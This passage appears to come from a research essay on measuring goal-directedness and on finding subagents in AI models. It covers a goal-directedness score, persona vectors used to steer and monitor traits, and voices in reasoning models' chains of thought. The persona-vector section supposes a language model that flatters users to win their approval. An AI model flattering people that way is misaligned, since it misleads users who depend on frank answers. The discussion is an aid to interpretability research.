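MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes/no test with a score. They ask how much better we can predict a system's behaviour if we assume that it pursues a given goal. For a single decision between k actions, the score is

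Goal-directedness = max over β of E[log π_β(d)] − log(1/k)

Here d is the action the system takes, and π_β(d) is the probability that a goal-seeking model assigns to that action. The number β sets how reliably the model chooses actions that serve the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at high values it nearly always picks the best action. The second term is the score of a random guess.

For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best model predicts that move with probability 0.8, which gives an average log-probability of −0.50. A random guess gives −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

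We can calculate the same score for B. Suppose B says yes exactly when there will be food, and its goal is for the person to attend parties with food and avoid those without. B's vote changes the outcome only a quarter of the time, but its goal-directedness is still 0.69. B's low chance of being pivotal reduces everything it can gain or lose by the same factor, which doesn't affect the score because the score doesn't depend on the scale of the goal. The score therefore shows whether B has any influence, but not how much. It would drop to 0 if B's vote never counted, because a system can't be goal-directed toward something it has no effect on.

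The score also doesn't distinguish the B that wants food from the food detector, because both vote the same way under the existing wiring. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only behaviour in the situations observed. They suggest that measuring it under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, could help distinguish true goals from accidental ones.

On the other hand, they criticise Kenton and colleagues' procedure for relying on labels. We must mark some variables as "mechanisms", such as the rule by which the mouse chooses, and the procedure can find an agent in a model with these labels but none in an equivalent model without them. This criticism seems fair, but their own measure also depends on the modeller's choices. If we count a part's own output as its goal, any part whose output is completely determined by its input gets the maximum score. We therefore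 have to choose a target outside the part, and if we choose the wrong one, a part with a strong goal may appear to have none.

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on a simulated agent crossing a small grid beside a cliff. The agent's score for the intended goal was 2.4 when it moved at random 10% of the time and 0.2 when it did so half the time. In another test, the agent always behaved optimally, but its score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 as the goal area grew from one square to four. A larger goal area is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. A subagent with modest aims could therefore score lower than an ambitious one that pursues its goal no more consistently.

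These results don't show whether the measure can find subagents inside a network, because applying it to hidden states was left to future work. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions whether any such measure could be objective. It finds conceptual and technical problems in the measure's definition and argues that it is also hard to tell where a goal begins and ends when looking for goals in a model's internal states. That conclusion seems too strong if the target and the set of situations are fixed, because the score then has a definite value. But if we ask how many goal-directed parts a network has without first fixing the variables, we shouldn't expect a single answer.

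### Personas in language models

Some directions in a language model's activations correspond to personality traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how researchers extract such a direction, called a persona vector, from a description of the trait. They collect activations from replies that show the trait and replies that don't, average each set, and subtract the second average from the first. For instance, if an activation averages 3 in flattering replies and 1 in frank ones, its entry in the vector is 2.

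Researchers can then add a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while it generates text. A positive multiple strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it, and neither requires retraining the model. Researchers can also monitor how strongly the direction is active, for example to catch an unwanted change in personality after further training.

Adding the vector is an intervention, so a change in the replies is good evidence that the direction can influence behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the trait's influence in ordinary use, because a large multiple may push the activations outside their normal range. The change also doesn't show that the direction corresponds to a subagent. A model might flatter people because some part of it pursues their approval, or because flattery is a habit learned in training. Adding the vector would produce more flattery in both cases.

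The adaptation test could help separate these explanations. We could tell the model that this user gives low ratings to anyone who agrees too readily, and check whether activity along the flattery direction falls. A fall would fit a part that seeks approval, although another part might have suppressed the flattery in response to the instruction. If activity doesn't fall, habit is the simpler explanation. Adding the vector and observing more flattery can't replace this test, because adding the vector changes the model's behaviour without changing what that behaviour achieves.

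Counting personas is also difficult. The same textbook describes work based on the "Big Five" model of personality, which places people on five scales, such as introversion to extraversion. The researchers extracted one vector for each end of each scale, ten in total, and found that they could combine traits by adding and subtracting vectors. We could count these as ten subagents, or as five that can each push in two directions. If the vectors' effects on the outcome add up, the choice doesn't change their combined scores. But the effects on the replies may not add up, even though the vectors can be added, and then counting ten subagents can give different shares of credit than counting five.

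### Debates inside a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and some of it reads like a conversation. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that the reasoning of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, varies much more in personality and expertise than that of models not trained to reason. The paper calls this pattern a "society of thought" and proposes that it helps the models reason well.

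*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), by the same team, goes further and says that the conversational structure causally accounts for the models' higher accuracy on hard problems. The evidence comes from prompting and amplifying conversation among several parties. The paper also reports that conversational behaviour increases when training rewards a model only for correct answers.

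An intervention of this kind is better evidence than a correlation between debate and accuracy, since harder problems might produce both longer debates and different results. But it changes the style of the whole conversation, so it shows that style affects accuracy without showing how much any one voice contributes. A model might benefit simply from checking its work more often, whichever voice appears to do the checking.

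*DialogueReason* (2025) suggests a way to divide up the working. Following Marvin Minsky's idea that a mind is a society of simple agents, it attributes the word "Wait..." to a reflection agent, and proposes similar agents for analogies and counterexamples. Since this is an interpretation of the text and not an experiment, another reader could assign every objection to a single sceptic, or identify a different critic for each topic. These readings would give us different players, and so possibly different shares of credit for the same answer.

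Once we have chosen a division, measuring each voice's influence is fairly straightforward, because we can edit the model's written reasoning. With four voices, there are 16 coalitions. For each one, we could delete what the missing voices wrote, let the model finish, and record how often it answers correctly. We would also have to choose between measuring a voice's total effect, by letting the remaining voices write new replies after the deletion, and measuring its direct effect, by keeping their words as they were.

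A voice with a large score might not want anything. Suppose one voice always objects to the current answer. Deleting it might lower accuracy a great deal, but it has no preferred answer and would object just as readily to its own earlier suggestion. We would have better evidence of a preference if a voice defended the same outcome across many conversations and changed its arguments when the old ones stopped working.

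Even then, the preference might belong to a character rather than to a part of the model. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* leaves open whether a model simulates a discussion directly or simulates a mind that holds one. A novelist can write an argument between a glutton and a miser without having one part that wants food and another that wants money. To show that a model has such parts, researchers would need to find activity that carries the preference even when the character isn't speaking, and show that changing this activity changes what the model does.
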